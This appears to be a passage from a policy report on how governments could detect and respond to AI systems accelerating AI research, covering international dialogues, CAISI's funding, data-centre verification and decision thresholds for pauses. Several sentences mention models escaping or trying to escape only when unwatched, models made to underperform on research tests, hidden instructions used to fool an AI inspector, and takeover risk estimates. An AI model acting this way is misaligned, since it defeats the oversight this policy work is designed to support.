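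Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations. At those talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides left chip export controls out of the discussion.

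After President Xi's visit to Washington later that week, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced an incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Bessent described the agenda in a speech on November 10. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his hope that the two countries would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents.

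Human command is the topic closest to self-acceleration, since fully automated research would leave people with little command, but none of these topics addresses self-acceleration directly. Testing before release would miss a model that a company used only for its own research. The incident channel, like the reporting laws in California and New York, would miss a company that tripled its development speed without anything going wrong. IFP wants the United States to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying limits.

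The channel itself also needs work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Experts quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite mistrust and American accusations that China steals AI technology. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two capitals need "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes.

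Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement does not cover how companies develop AI.

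For now, the dialogue is better suited to passing on a warning than to negotiating a limit. The two sides could use it to report an acceleration if they agreed that a large enough one counts as an incident, even when nobody has been hurt.

### National AI institutes and the Manchester Compact

Allies have a more technical channel in the institutes that several governments use to test advanced AI, including CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. The institutes launched an international network in November 2024, without China as a founding member. The network has concentrated on the science of testing models, so it is a natural place to agree on how to measure research automation. IFP recommends that countries with such institutes develop joint guidelines on automated AI research and the technical means to verify limits on it. The institutes could compare findings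 in confidence, but they advise governments and cannot commit them to a pause.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact deals with self-acceleration more directly. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement and improve itself in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) names recursive self-improvement as a "dangerous tipping point". Britain wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China, to agree to the Compact during its presidency in 2027. It has four aims:

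- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third aims could cover self-acceleration if countries agreed to report how much AI research people no longer supervise. But none of the four aims limits the speed of research or commits a government to act when a company accelerates. Countries may also endorse human control without being able to guarantee it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on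 more powerful systems.

*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) points out that the Compact needs both Washington and Beijing. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that Washington will resist anything resembling global regulation. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain is seeking an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. If the talks stall, Britain could have neither an agreement nor a dedicated law.

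Other parts of the plan depend less on a summit. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's help with testing, and the institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Those standards could define a level of research automation that governments should report to one another. The United States and China could adopt that definition for their own incident channel even if neither signed the Compact.

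## The staff, access and tools that stronger measures need

A government's own experts have to confirm that an AI company's research has sped up before the government can warn its allies or order the company to stop. In the United States that job would fall to CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

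### CAISI's money, powers and access

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP puts the total for the 2026 budget year at about $15 million, because CAISI could also draw on a loan from a federal technology fund. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's regular budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027. Congress was still negotiating in November, and the stopgap law funding the government expires on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

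CAISI cannot compel a company to do anything. Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, tasks it with making voluntary agreements with developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that nobody in the federal government is legally required to listen to it.

CAISI has better access to models than its powers suggest. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

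But the agreements provide for tests before public release, and those tests may miss a long period of internal use. NIST also tells CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", and its examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, not automated AI research.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director has filled in since. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on advanced models.

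Britain's institute has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer puts the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. It also has better connections, as its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. When OpenAI and Anthropic described the testing of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, they listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found. The US government could match much of the British institute's funding, staffing and connections without giving CAISI any power to compel companies.

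### What $84 million would buy

IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. The total follows from the assumptions in its costing: about $350,000 a year for each employee, another 10% for overheads, and then 10% on top for contracts and 8% for compute. In millions of dollars:

$$184 \times 0.35 \times 1.10 \times 1.18 \approx 84$$

The same assumptions give a rough idea of how many people other budgets could support, although actual staff numbers may differ.

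| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Staff it could support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's regular funding in 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, with the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | A House bill to put CAISI into law | 44 |
| $28 million | The administration's request for 2027 | 62 |
| $84 million | IFP's proposal | 184 |
| $100 million | The draft Great American AI Act | 220 |

The House Science Committee advanced the $20 million bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that some members wanted closer to $100 million, but a House rule kept them from going above a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

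Stationing evaluators at companies would quickly use up a small agency's staff. Four evaluators at each of six companies would be 24 people, more than CAISI's regular budget could support even if CAISI did nothing else. At an agency with 184 staff, the same team would be about an eighth of the workforce.

Even $84 million may be too little. IFP based that figure on the work that the administration's AI Action Plan already assigns to CAISI, and it expects a coordinated response to automated research to need substantially more. The compute share is less than $6 million a year, which is not enough to buy two of the rack-sized AI systems that IFP prices at over $3 million each. CAISI would therefore have to rent hardware or test models on the companies' own machines, where the companies could observe the tests.

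IFP considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size. It wants CAISI to place staff inside companies, organise outside evaluators, pay companies to do priority safety work, and have a direct line to a cabinet member or senior White House official.

A version of that direct line may already be forming. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan for three senior CAISI officials to move there and report to the President's science adviser and the national cyber director. ABC News found that some critics fear the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry, while other people expect the move to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A direct line is useful if findings reach the White House unedited. If the White House also uses it to tell officials what to test or report, a warning about a favoured company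 could go unreported.

### What each rung needs on the first day

An order is of little use if officials still have to recruit the people who will carry it out.

| Rung | Needed at once | Exists | Being built | Does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced monitoring | A contact at each company and a standard form | Voluntary agreements with several developers | A system for reporting incidents | An agreed measure of research automation |
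| Compute reporting | A drafted order and a way to check the totals | A proposed rule from 2024 | Proposals only | A register of AI chips |
| Resident evaluators | Staff with clearances, secure rooms and agreed tests | Short-term testing, with classified settings available | Tests for hacking and chemistry | Enough staff, and a good test for self-improvement |
| Stop order | A drafted order, evidence to support it and proof of compliance | Export control letters | Bills with a purpose-made power | A reliable way to confirm that staff have stopped using a model |
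| Mandatory pause | A statute, inspectors and a way to check data centres | Courts that could enforce a statute | Early research on verification | The statute, the inspectors and proven tools |
| Convening other states | People to call abroad and a way to check promises | A US-China dialogue and a network of AI institutes | An incident channel with China | Checks that a rival would trust |

Drafting orders in advance would be the cheapest gap to fill. In January 2024 the Biden administration used an emergency production law to collect information from AI developers, and that September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but it never finished the rule. Officials could update the draft and keep it ready, though they would probably need to add questions about how much research AI does. A list of round-the-clock contacts at each company would cost almost nothing.

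Agreed tests will take longer to develop. On October 28 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, its first benchmark from a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem is meant to help agencies judge the risk a model poses in chemistry. Self-improvement is harder to test because a short test cannot show how much a model speeds up a company's work.

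The Institute for Security and Technology found that proposed federal duties also depend on trained assessors who do not exist yet. Stan reports that six companies plan to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, so they will be recruiting from a very small profession at the same time. CAISI would have to compete with them for the same people while offering government pay.

Only some of the secure facilities these measures need are available. A room with no network connection may be enough for reading a company's logs, but a model that can automate AI research needs far more protection, because a state that stole its weights could use them to speed up its own programme. IFP wants the government to build a highly secure cluster that companies could move such a model to in an emergency. The cluster would also be a safer place to test models that might try to escape.

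RAND estimates that a trial version of the cluster would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale one $277–345 million. Even the trial version would cost more than twice CAISI's 2026 funding. RAND thinks the cluster needs no new science, but IFP notes that no commercial AI data centre is close to the highest of the security levels it recommends.

### How outsiders could check a data centre

IFP thinks the United States may be able to enforce limits on its own companies without new technology, using the threat of legal action. A deal with China would be harder to enforce, because each side could gain by cheating. Today the two countries would probably have to inspect data centres on a large scale or shut them down. IFP describes four less intrusive methods:

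- Power meters would record how much electricity a data centre uses. Training a model from scratch tends to draw more power, in large synchronised peaks, than running a finished one.
- Secure parts of a chip would report what code it ran. Some chips already do a limited version of this.
- Inspectors would make spot checks, automatically re-running a few of the declared jobs to see whether the results match.
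- An AI inspector that both sides trust would read confidential records and report only whether anyone had broken the agreement. The operators would then wipe its memory.

Spot checks work like tax audits, since a small sample can deter cheating. If a fraction $p$ of the declared jobs breaks the rules and inspectors re-run $n$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

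Re-running 300 jobs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that breaks the rules if one job in a hundred does, but only a 26% chance if one in a thousand does. This calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false description. It also covers only jobs on the list, so a company that hid a whole cluster would go undetected.

Power meters could help enforce a halt on large training runs, although it is unclear whether they would still work if a company disguised its power use. They would be much less useful for detecting automated research, because its power use can look like that of ordinary customer service. An AI inspector would be more useful for this, because it could read the company's logs and judge whether a person or an AI system designed an experiment. The company might try to trick the inspector by hiding instructions in those logs.

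None of these methods is mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on verification. IFP proposes that CAISI and industry jointly lead a consortium to fund prototypes and set deadlines for them.

**Hardware testbeds** would give researchers real AI chips on which to build and try to break checking devices, such as meters. An ideal cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. Researchers could use a testbed to confirm that a meter survives a particular kind of tampering, but not that a company has installed the meter everywhere it should.

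Prize competitions would start with narrow problems, such as using power and temperature readings to work out what kind of job a data centre ran. Another target is cryptographic proof, using less computation, that a particular model produced a particular output. An earlier industry contest paid out more than $4 million and made some proofs of this general kind between 2.3 and 11.3 times faster on average, depending on the category.

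IFP also suggests a larger contest in which teams receive small clusters and sign mock agreements. Teams would win money for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest would expose weaknesses that a friendly test would miss, but teams could not do everything a real intelligence service might, such as blackmailing an employee or tampering with the chips before delivery.

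One of IFP's sample agreements would allow reinforcement learning only if its purpose was to make a model safer. IFP concedes that compliance with this rule may be impossible to verify, even in principle. This is a problem for IFP's own idea of pacing, which would move compute from making AI more capable to making it safer. Resident evaluators could question a US company's researchers about their purpose, but a foreign government might have to rely on the company's own account.

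**A fully verifiable data centre** would combine these devices in one building and show whether companies could run advanced AI there at a reasonable cost. US intelligence agencies would try to defeat the checks. If they failed, outsiders could have good evidence about the work in that building, but none about work elsewhere. IFP wants to keep it separate from the highly secure cluster because some checking devices could give spies or a rogue model a new way in.

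Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared sites by combining satellite and infrared images, intercepted messages, human sources and records of chip sales, much as they track nuclear material. These methods are better at finding large buildings full of chips than at finding small clusters or showing what the chips are running.

Who develops the tools also affects whether other countries will trust them. IFP accepts that foreign governments may trust technology less if the US government helped build it, but thinks speed matters more. That makes sense for getting a prototype soon. For a deal with China, though, Chinese engineers would need to examine the devices themselves, and starting early would mean fewer surprises in a crisis.

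### A real test in 2026

The release of Anthropic's Mythos gave the US government a real test, in addition to exercises like RAND's. According to IFP, the White House set up a task force in haste, and bank chief executives had a sudden meeting with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. Weeks after the release, the agency that protects US critical infrastructure still did not have access to the model.

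Transformer, citing Politico, reports that the people who weighed in on the response were the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, the national cyber director, the official in charge of export controls and three White House aides. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days before the government restricted it, and CAISI's director received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer found little sign that this work affected the decision. It attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the President.

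The government had a competent testing team but no dependable way to get the team's results to decision-makers. In a 2024 preparedness study, Wasil and colleagues had imagined a similar failure, in which officials receive a warning but do not know what to do with it.

Self-acceleration would be a harder test, because officials could not try out a model that only a company's own staff can use. A useful drill might therefore begin with a phone call from an evaluator who thinks a company's research has tripled in speed, while the company attributes the increase to new chips. Participants would have to decide whom to tell, what further data to demand and which law lets them demand it. IFP thinks its proposed CAISI guidelines would be valuable mainly because they would make the government and industry plan together for the "day after" explosive growth.

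### Whether being ready makes intervention more likely

Preparation could make strong measures too tempting. Once a government has inspectors on hand and an order ready to sign, it can intervene with little effort, and an agency with a large new budget will want to show that it needed the money. Verification tools would also allow some limits that countries would otherwise never attempt, which is why IFP wants them.

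But the US government had almost none of this capacity in June 2026 and still took two models offline for everyone. Being unprepared made its response cruder. IFP similarly argues that without verification, slowing AI down could in practice mean stopping it, because nobody could check compliance with a narrower limit.

Suppose an unprepared government has a one in ten chance of issuing a stop order in a given year, and the order lasts 18 days, as the controls on Fable 5 did. Companies would then spend an average of 1.8 days a year under restriction. If better testing shortened the order to six days, the average would be lower as long as the chance of an order stayed below three in ten. The probabilities and the six-day figure are invented, but they show that readiness can make orders more common and still reduce the total time companies spend under them.

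The objection is stronger against drafted orders, which mostly make action faster, than against good tests, which can give officials a reason to hold back or to lift an order early. For example, CAISI's check of Anthropic's new safeguards supported the case for bringing Fable 5 back. Evaluators and tests therefore deserve funding first.

The risk of misuse also grows if the same officials control both the testing and the orders, which could happen if CAISI's senior staff move to the White House. Congress could reduce that risk by establishing CAISI in law and requiring it to send each finding to the White House and the relevant congressional committees at the same time.

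## Matching the response to uncertain evidence

Even a well-staffed CAISI would rarely be certain that a company's research was accelerating dangerously, so officials would have to choose a rung while still in doubt. A short calculation shows how confident they would need to be to justify each rung.

### A simple model

The calculation uses four quantities:

- $p$ is the probability that the acceleration is dangerous.
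- $L$ is the loss if it is dangerous and the government does nothing.
- $c$ is the cost of a rung, which people bear even if there was no danger.
- $r$ is the share of $L$ that remains under the rung.

The expected loss under a rung is $c + prL$. A government should move from rung 1 to a stronger rung 2 once

$$p > \frac{c_2 - c_1}{(r_1 - r_2)L}$$

The top of the fraction is the extra cost of the stronger rung, and the bottom is the extra loss that rung prevents if the danger is real. The figures below are invented and use $L = 1000$. Each rung's cost includes the cost of the milder measures that stay in place.

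| Response | $c$ | $r$ | Best choice when $p$ is | Expected loss at 1% | At 5% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 1 | Below 0.5% | 10 | 50 | 300 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5% to 2% | 9 | 41 | 241 |
| Resident evaluators | 5 | 0.6 | 2% to 13.75% | 11 | 35 | 185 |
| Pause | 60 | 0.2 | Above 13.75% | 62 | 70 | 120 |

Sending evaluators costs 4 more than monitoring and prevents another 200 of loss if the danger is real, so it is worth doing once $p$, the probability that the danger is real, exceeds 4/200, or 2%. A pause costs another 55 and prevents another 400 of loss, so it is worth adding once $p$ exceeds 55/400, or 13.75%.

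If a government paused at exactly 13.75%, there would turn out to have been no danger about six times in seven. Those pauses would not be mistakes, just as buying insurance is not a mistake when the house never burns down. The switching points depend heavily on $L$. Someone who expects a loss ten times as large, with the same costs, should favor a pause at about 1.4%.

### When to skip a rung

If the evidence suddenly gets much stronger, a government should skip the intermediate responses. For example, a government that is only monitoring when $p$ rises from 1% to 30% should go straight to a pause, because sending evaluators without pausing would leave the expected loss 65 higher than a pause would. If the pause needs evaluators to check compliance, officials should send them at the same time.

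Some rungs are never the best choice, whatever the probability. Suppose a stop order costs 40 and leaves half of $L$. It would beat evaluators only above 35%, but a pause would beat it from 6.7%. For the stop order to be the best choice at some probability, it would have to cost less than 18.75. A short order against a single model might cost that little. At a cost of 10, it would be the best choice between 5% and 16.7%.

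### How much a rung prevents

The share $r$ may be even harder to estimate than $p$. *How to pace the US frontier*, a tentative plan for regulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a full-speed takeoff a 75% chance of leading to irreversible AI takeover. Under the plan, outside assessors who capped each company's risk might reduce that to around 40%. This implies an $r$ of about 0.53, but the group offers these numbers only as an example.

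*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model on the same example. The result depends on how much protection each month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If the research achieves nothing, a slowdown can make things worse. In one case, limiting capability research to about 8% of a company's compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous models in use. In such a case $r$ is greater than 1, and the rung would be a mistake even if it had no other drawbacks.

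Rivals also affect $r$. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing states and finds conditions under which the leader prefers to pause while the laggard races to overtake it. If a rival's progress caused a national pause to leave half of $L$ instead of a fifth, the switching point would rise from 13.75% to 55%.

### False alarms

New evidence changes $p$. Imagine an alarm, such as a test result or an evaluator's report, that sounds in 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. After it sounds, the probability of danger is

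$$\frac{0.8p}{0.8p + 0.1(1-p)}$$

If officials thought the probability was 5% before the alarm, it rises to about 30%, which justifies a pause. If they started at 1%, it rises to about 7.5%, which justifies evaluators. With these numbers, one alarm justifies a pause only if the starting probability was at least about 2%.

If the starting probability of danger is 5%, 50 out of 1,000 cases are dangerous and 950 are harmless. The alarm sounds in 40 of the dangerous cases and 95 of the harmless ones, so about 70% of alarms are false. A pause still has the lowest expected loss, but after a few needless pauses the government could lose the public support it needs for the next one.

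The alarm's accuracy therefore matters a great deal. If it sounded in 30% of harmless cases, it would raise a starting probability of 5% to only about 12%, which is too low to justify a pause. A second alarm helps if it is independent, raising a probability of 7.5% to 39%. Two reports that rely on the same company's data may provide little more evidence than one. METR's finding about Anthropic is a real example of such an alarm, but nobody knows its error rates.

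The absence of an alarm is also evidence. It lowers the probability from 5% to 1.2%, at which point monitoring would be enough. But if the evaluators are the people who would raise the alarm, officials should hesitate to withdraw them just because they haven't raised one, and lifting a measure may need a different threshold from imposing it. The absence of warnings can also be misleading. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that fewer reports of escaping models could mean that models have stopped trying to escape, or that they try only when nobody is watching.

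### Slow governments and fast AI

The switching points assume that a rung works immediately. If a pause takes $d$ months to set up, and the expected loss from doing nothing doubles every $T$ months, officials have to begin when $p$ reaches

$$p^* \times 2^{-d/T}$$

where $p^*$ is the original switching point. For the pause, that gives:

| Time to set up the pause | Expected loss doubles every six months | Every three months |
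|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75% | 13.75% |
| 3 months | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| 6 months | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| 12 months | 3.4% | 0.9% |

Most of the SAFE Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the expected loss doubled every six months, Congress would have to pass the bill when $p$ was only 1.7% to have a pause ready in time. Danger could grow faster. In Gan's scenario, the monthly hazard rises about 255-fold over 18 months, doubling roughly every two and a quarter months.

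Officials can draft a pause order and hire inspectors when $p$ is 1.7%, then decide whether to use them when $p$ is clearer. If they start preparing late, some of the harm may happen before the pause takes effect. That increases $r$, just as a rival's progress does, so a pause that was worth ordering may no longer be worth it six months later.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Developers can build next year on land they spare this year, but nobody can restore the wilderness after they build. If people will know more next year about what the land is worth, sparing it now has extra value. The OECD describes this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action.

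Restraining AI research early and waiting for better evidence can both do permanent harm. Waiting could lead to a permanent loss of control over AI, which is a reason to restrain research early. But a pause could also do permanent harm, for example if a country loses its lead or patients die before a treatment arrives, which is a reason to wait.

Suppose $p$ is 15% and a test will show in three months whether the danger is real. The full pause costs 60. Lifting it after three months would reduce its cost to 10, plus 5 for the evaluators who stay. If the danger can no longer be stopped by the time of the test, the government suffers the loss that remains with evaluators in place.

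| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Commit to the full pause now | 90 |
| Pause now, and lift the pause if the test finds no danger | 52 |
| Keep evaluators in place and pause only if the test finds danger | 43 |
| The same, if half of real dangers are past stopping by then | 69 |

If the government can lift a pause early, waiting is better than pausing only when fewer than about 16% of real dangers would be impossible to stop by the time of the test. If the government has to commit to the full pause, waiting is better unless that share exceeds about 90%. A pause that is easy to lift is therefore worth using on much weaker evidence.

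The argument for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn the same things whether or not development went ahead. People may be able to learn some facts about AI only by building a more capable model. A complete pause would prevent that, although people could still study existing models.

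This affects when to pause as well as whether to. In Gan's scenario, a late pause can increase the risk because existing models remain dangerous while research stops, even though three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start still reduces the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because the company returns with more compute and passes through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the risk. If safety research instead becomes more productive as models improve, and its early results lose value, the best time to start is around month nine.

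In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a case for pausing later still. He considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths, so delaying it could mean that more people die. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, so that researchers can study the real system. That works only if the system stays under control during the pause. A company already using it to run its own research would be taking much of the risk before the pause began.

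### What the bills' triggers imply

None of the three stop-order bills states how probable a disaster has to be. Under the U.S. House's July FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Secretary could take "impending" to mean one chance in ten or near certainty. If a court took the word to mean more likely than not, the Secretary could not issue the cheap stop order described above until $p$ passed 50%, even though the order would be worth using from 5%. Waiting for 50% would make sense only if $L$ were 100 instead of 1,000.

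The Act also applies the same test to an incident that injures 51 people and one that kills everyone, even though a larger loss should justify action at a lower probability. Its rules for routine assessments are closer to the model, because evaluators would judge whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for an AI model's benefits to outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. Congress could use similar wording for emergency orders.

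The sequence of steps fits the model well, because the 45-day order requires less evidence than the 90-day one. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary would also have to end an order once the risk had passed. Short orders that officials must lift do less harm when the alarm is false, so weaker evidence can justify them.

Accounts of what would trigger the AI Kill Switch Act vary. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), officials could slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which might describe any advanced model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes shutdowns after catastrophic incidents, when much of the loss would already have happened. The bill's text is between these accounts, because it requires specific events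 but most of them need not cause harm. None of these events would occur at a company whose AI did research exactly as instructed, so officials could infer almost nothing about self-acceleration from their absence.

The AI Futures Project proposes, as an example, keeping each company's existential risk below 1% a month. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the combined chance of disaster would be about 42%. The group contrasts this with US aviation rules, which allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It accepts such a high limit because it is asking what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

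Even that may be too much to promise. Gan studies a similar limit, about 1.6% per company per month, together with a promise to delay AI by no more than a year. No policy can guarantee both if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

### Objections to the calculation

Estimates of $p$ vary widely. Besides the 75% figure, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a 25% forecast of AI takeover by 2100 and surveys with medians of 5% to 10%. These estimates are not directly comparable. The 75% assumes a full-speed takeoff, so it should be higher than forecasts that allow for AI never reaching one. If we use each as $p$ anyway, with the invented costs above, all of them justify evaluators but only the two highest justify a pause. People who disagree greatly about the danger can therefore still agree on evaluators as the next step.

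They may also disagree about what an alarm means. Someone who expects AI progress to stall soon might think the alarm would sound in 60% of harmless cases. An alarm would then raise their probability from 5% to only 6.6%, while someone who trusts the alarm would go from 5% to nearly 30%. This is one way to understand Toner and colleagues' warning that more data may not settle the dispute.

Another objection is that $c$ and $L$ have no common unit. A pause could deprive customers of better services and patients of new treatments, while the loss it prevents could be human extinction. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. Launching immediately would then raise average life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone was above 97%. Someone who also cares about future generations could refuse to launch even at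 a 1% risk.

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability of it above zero would justify any measure that reduced that probability, so this approach does not help. Winter and Bullock (2026) add in *Radical Optionality* that the benefits might be just as "infinite", since powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Gan avoids the problem by reporting the risk of catastrophe and the loss to customers separately, so that readers can decide whether the trade is a good one. Under one policy, an 8% risk of catastrophe remains and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

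Companies can also influence the evidence. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to attract investment, which could produce false alarms. A company that fears regulation has an incentive to understate its progress. The AI Futures Project expects companies to put pressure on risk assessors, and warns they might make models do badly on purpose on tests of AI research. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on such tasks and having AI systems search the company's research for signs of it.

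In the model, if companies hid half of the dangerous cases that the alarm would have caught, it would sound in only 40% of all dangerous cases. The absence of an alarm would then lower the probability of danger from 5% to 3.4%, instead of to 1.2%, and 3.4% is still high enough to justify sending evaluators. A government that suspects concealment should therefore send them without waiting for an alarm.

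### Rules that work under many assumptions

Officials could choose the response with the smallest maximum regret instead of settling on one value of $p$. Regret is the gap between a response's expected loss and that of the best response at the same $p$. If $p$ could be anywhere from 1% to 25%, the maximum regret is 45 for evaluators and 53 for a pause, so evaluators are the safer choice. If the range extends to 30%, the maximum for evaluators rises to 65 and a pause becomes the safer choice. People would still argue about which probabilities to take seriously.

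Winter and Bullock would have governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. They argue that a measure could be worthwhile even with a 95% chance of being wasted, because the possible benefits are so large and building institutions takes years. Toner and colleagues likewise suggest low-regret steps, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks and emergency plans for sudden jumps in capability. These steps are easy to justify for almost any value of $p$, but they don't determine when officials should use the powers they have built up.

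A limit that changes with the evidence would give governments some guidance. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator and a company that is more willing than society to take risks. Both learn about the technology as time passes and as the company scales it up. The regulator caps how far the company can scale in each period and adjusts the cap as new information arrives. This rule gives the best worst-case guarantee of any in the model, however the company learns. Among the rules with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

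The result favours a moving cap over a fixed one, but a government would have trouble applying it to self-acceleration. It assumes that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled its technology, and that both start with the same estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous.

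## Fixed triggers or official judgement

A government can work out in advance when a pause would do more good than harm, sincerely plan to order one, and still not do so when the warning comes. Customers would immediately lose a service and investors would lose money, and both would complain. The harm that the pause would prevent is uncertain and might be a year away. If nothing bad happens after a pause, officials cannot prove that the pause was the reason.

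The White House acted quickly in June 2026, but it was worried about hacking. Officials have more reason to let faster AI research continue, because it promises economic growth and a longer lead over China. The December deadlines for AI companies did not cover the pace of research.

### The commitment problem

Companies can predict this reluctance and plan around it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always makes the best decision for current circumstances can get worse results than one that follows a rule. This can happen even if everyone agrees on the goal and the government knows exactly what its policies will do, because people act on what they expect the government to do later.

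"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government does not want houses. If people knew that the government would never build dams there, they would live elsewhere. But they expect it to protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and army engineers then build the dams.

An AI company could do much the same. Suppose it is deciding whether to keep the people who review its AI-run research. If it removes them, the research speeds up and customers come to depend on the results. A year later, the government receives a warning. The costs below are invented.

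| What happens | Cost to the company | Cost to the country, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its reviewers | 10 | 10 |
| It removes them, and the government halts the research | 40 | 60 |
| It removes them, and the government does nothing | 0 | 50 |

By the time of the warning, the country would lose 60 from a halt and 50 if the government did nothing, so even a competent and public-spirited government does nothing. The company expects this and removes its reviewers. If it had been certain of a halt, it would have kept them, the country would have lost only 10, and the government would not have needed to order one. Even an uncertain threat can work, because the company will keep its reviewers if it thinks the chance of a halt is above 10/40, or 25%.

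Economists call this a time consistency problem. The Nobel Prize (2004) committee, which honoured Kydland and Prescott, noted that it affects many policy decisions.

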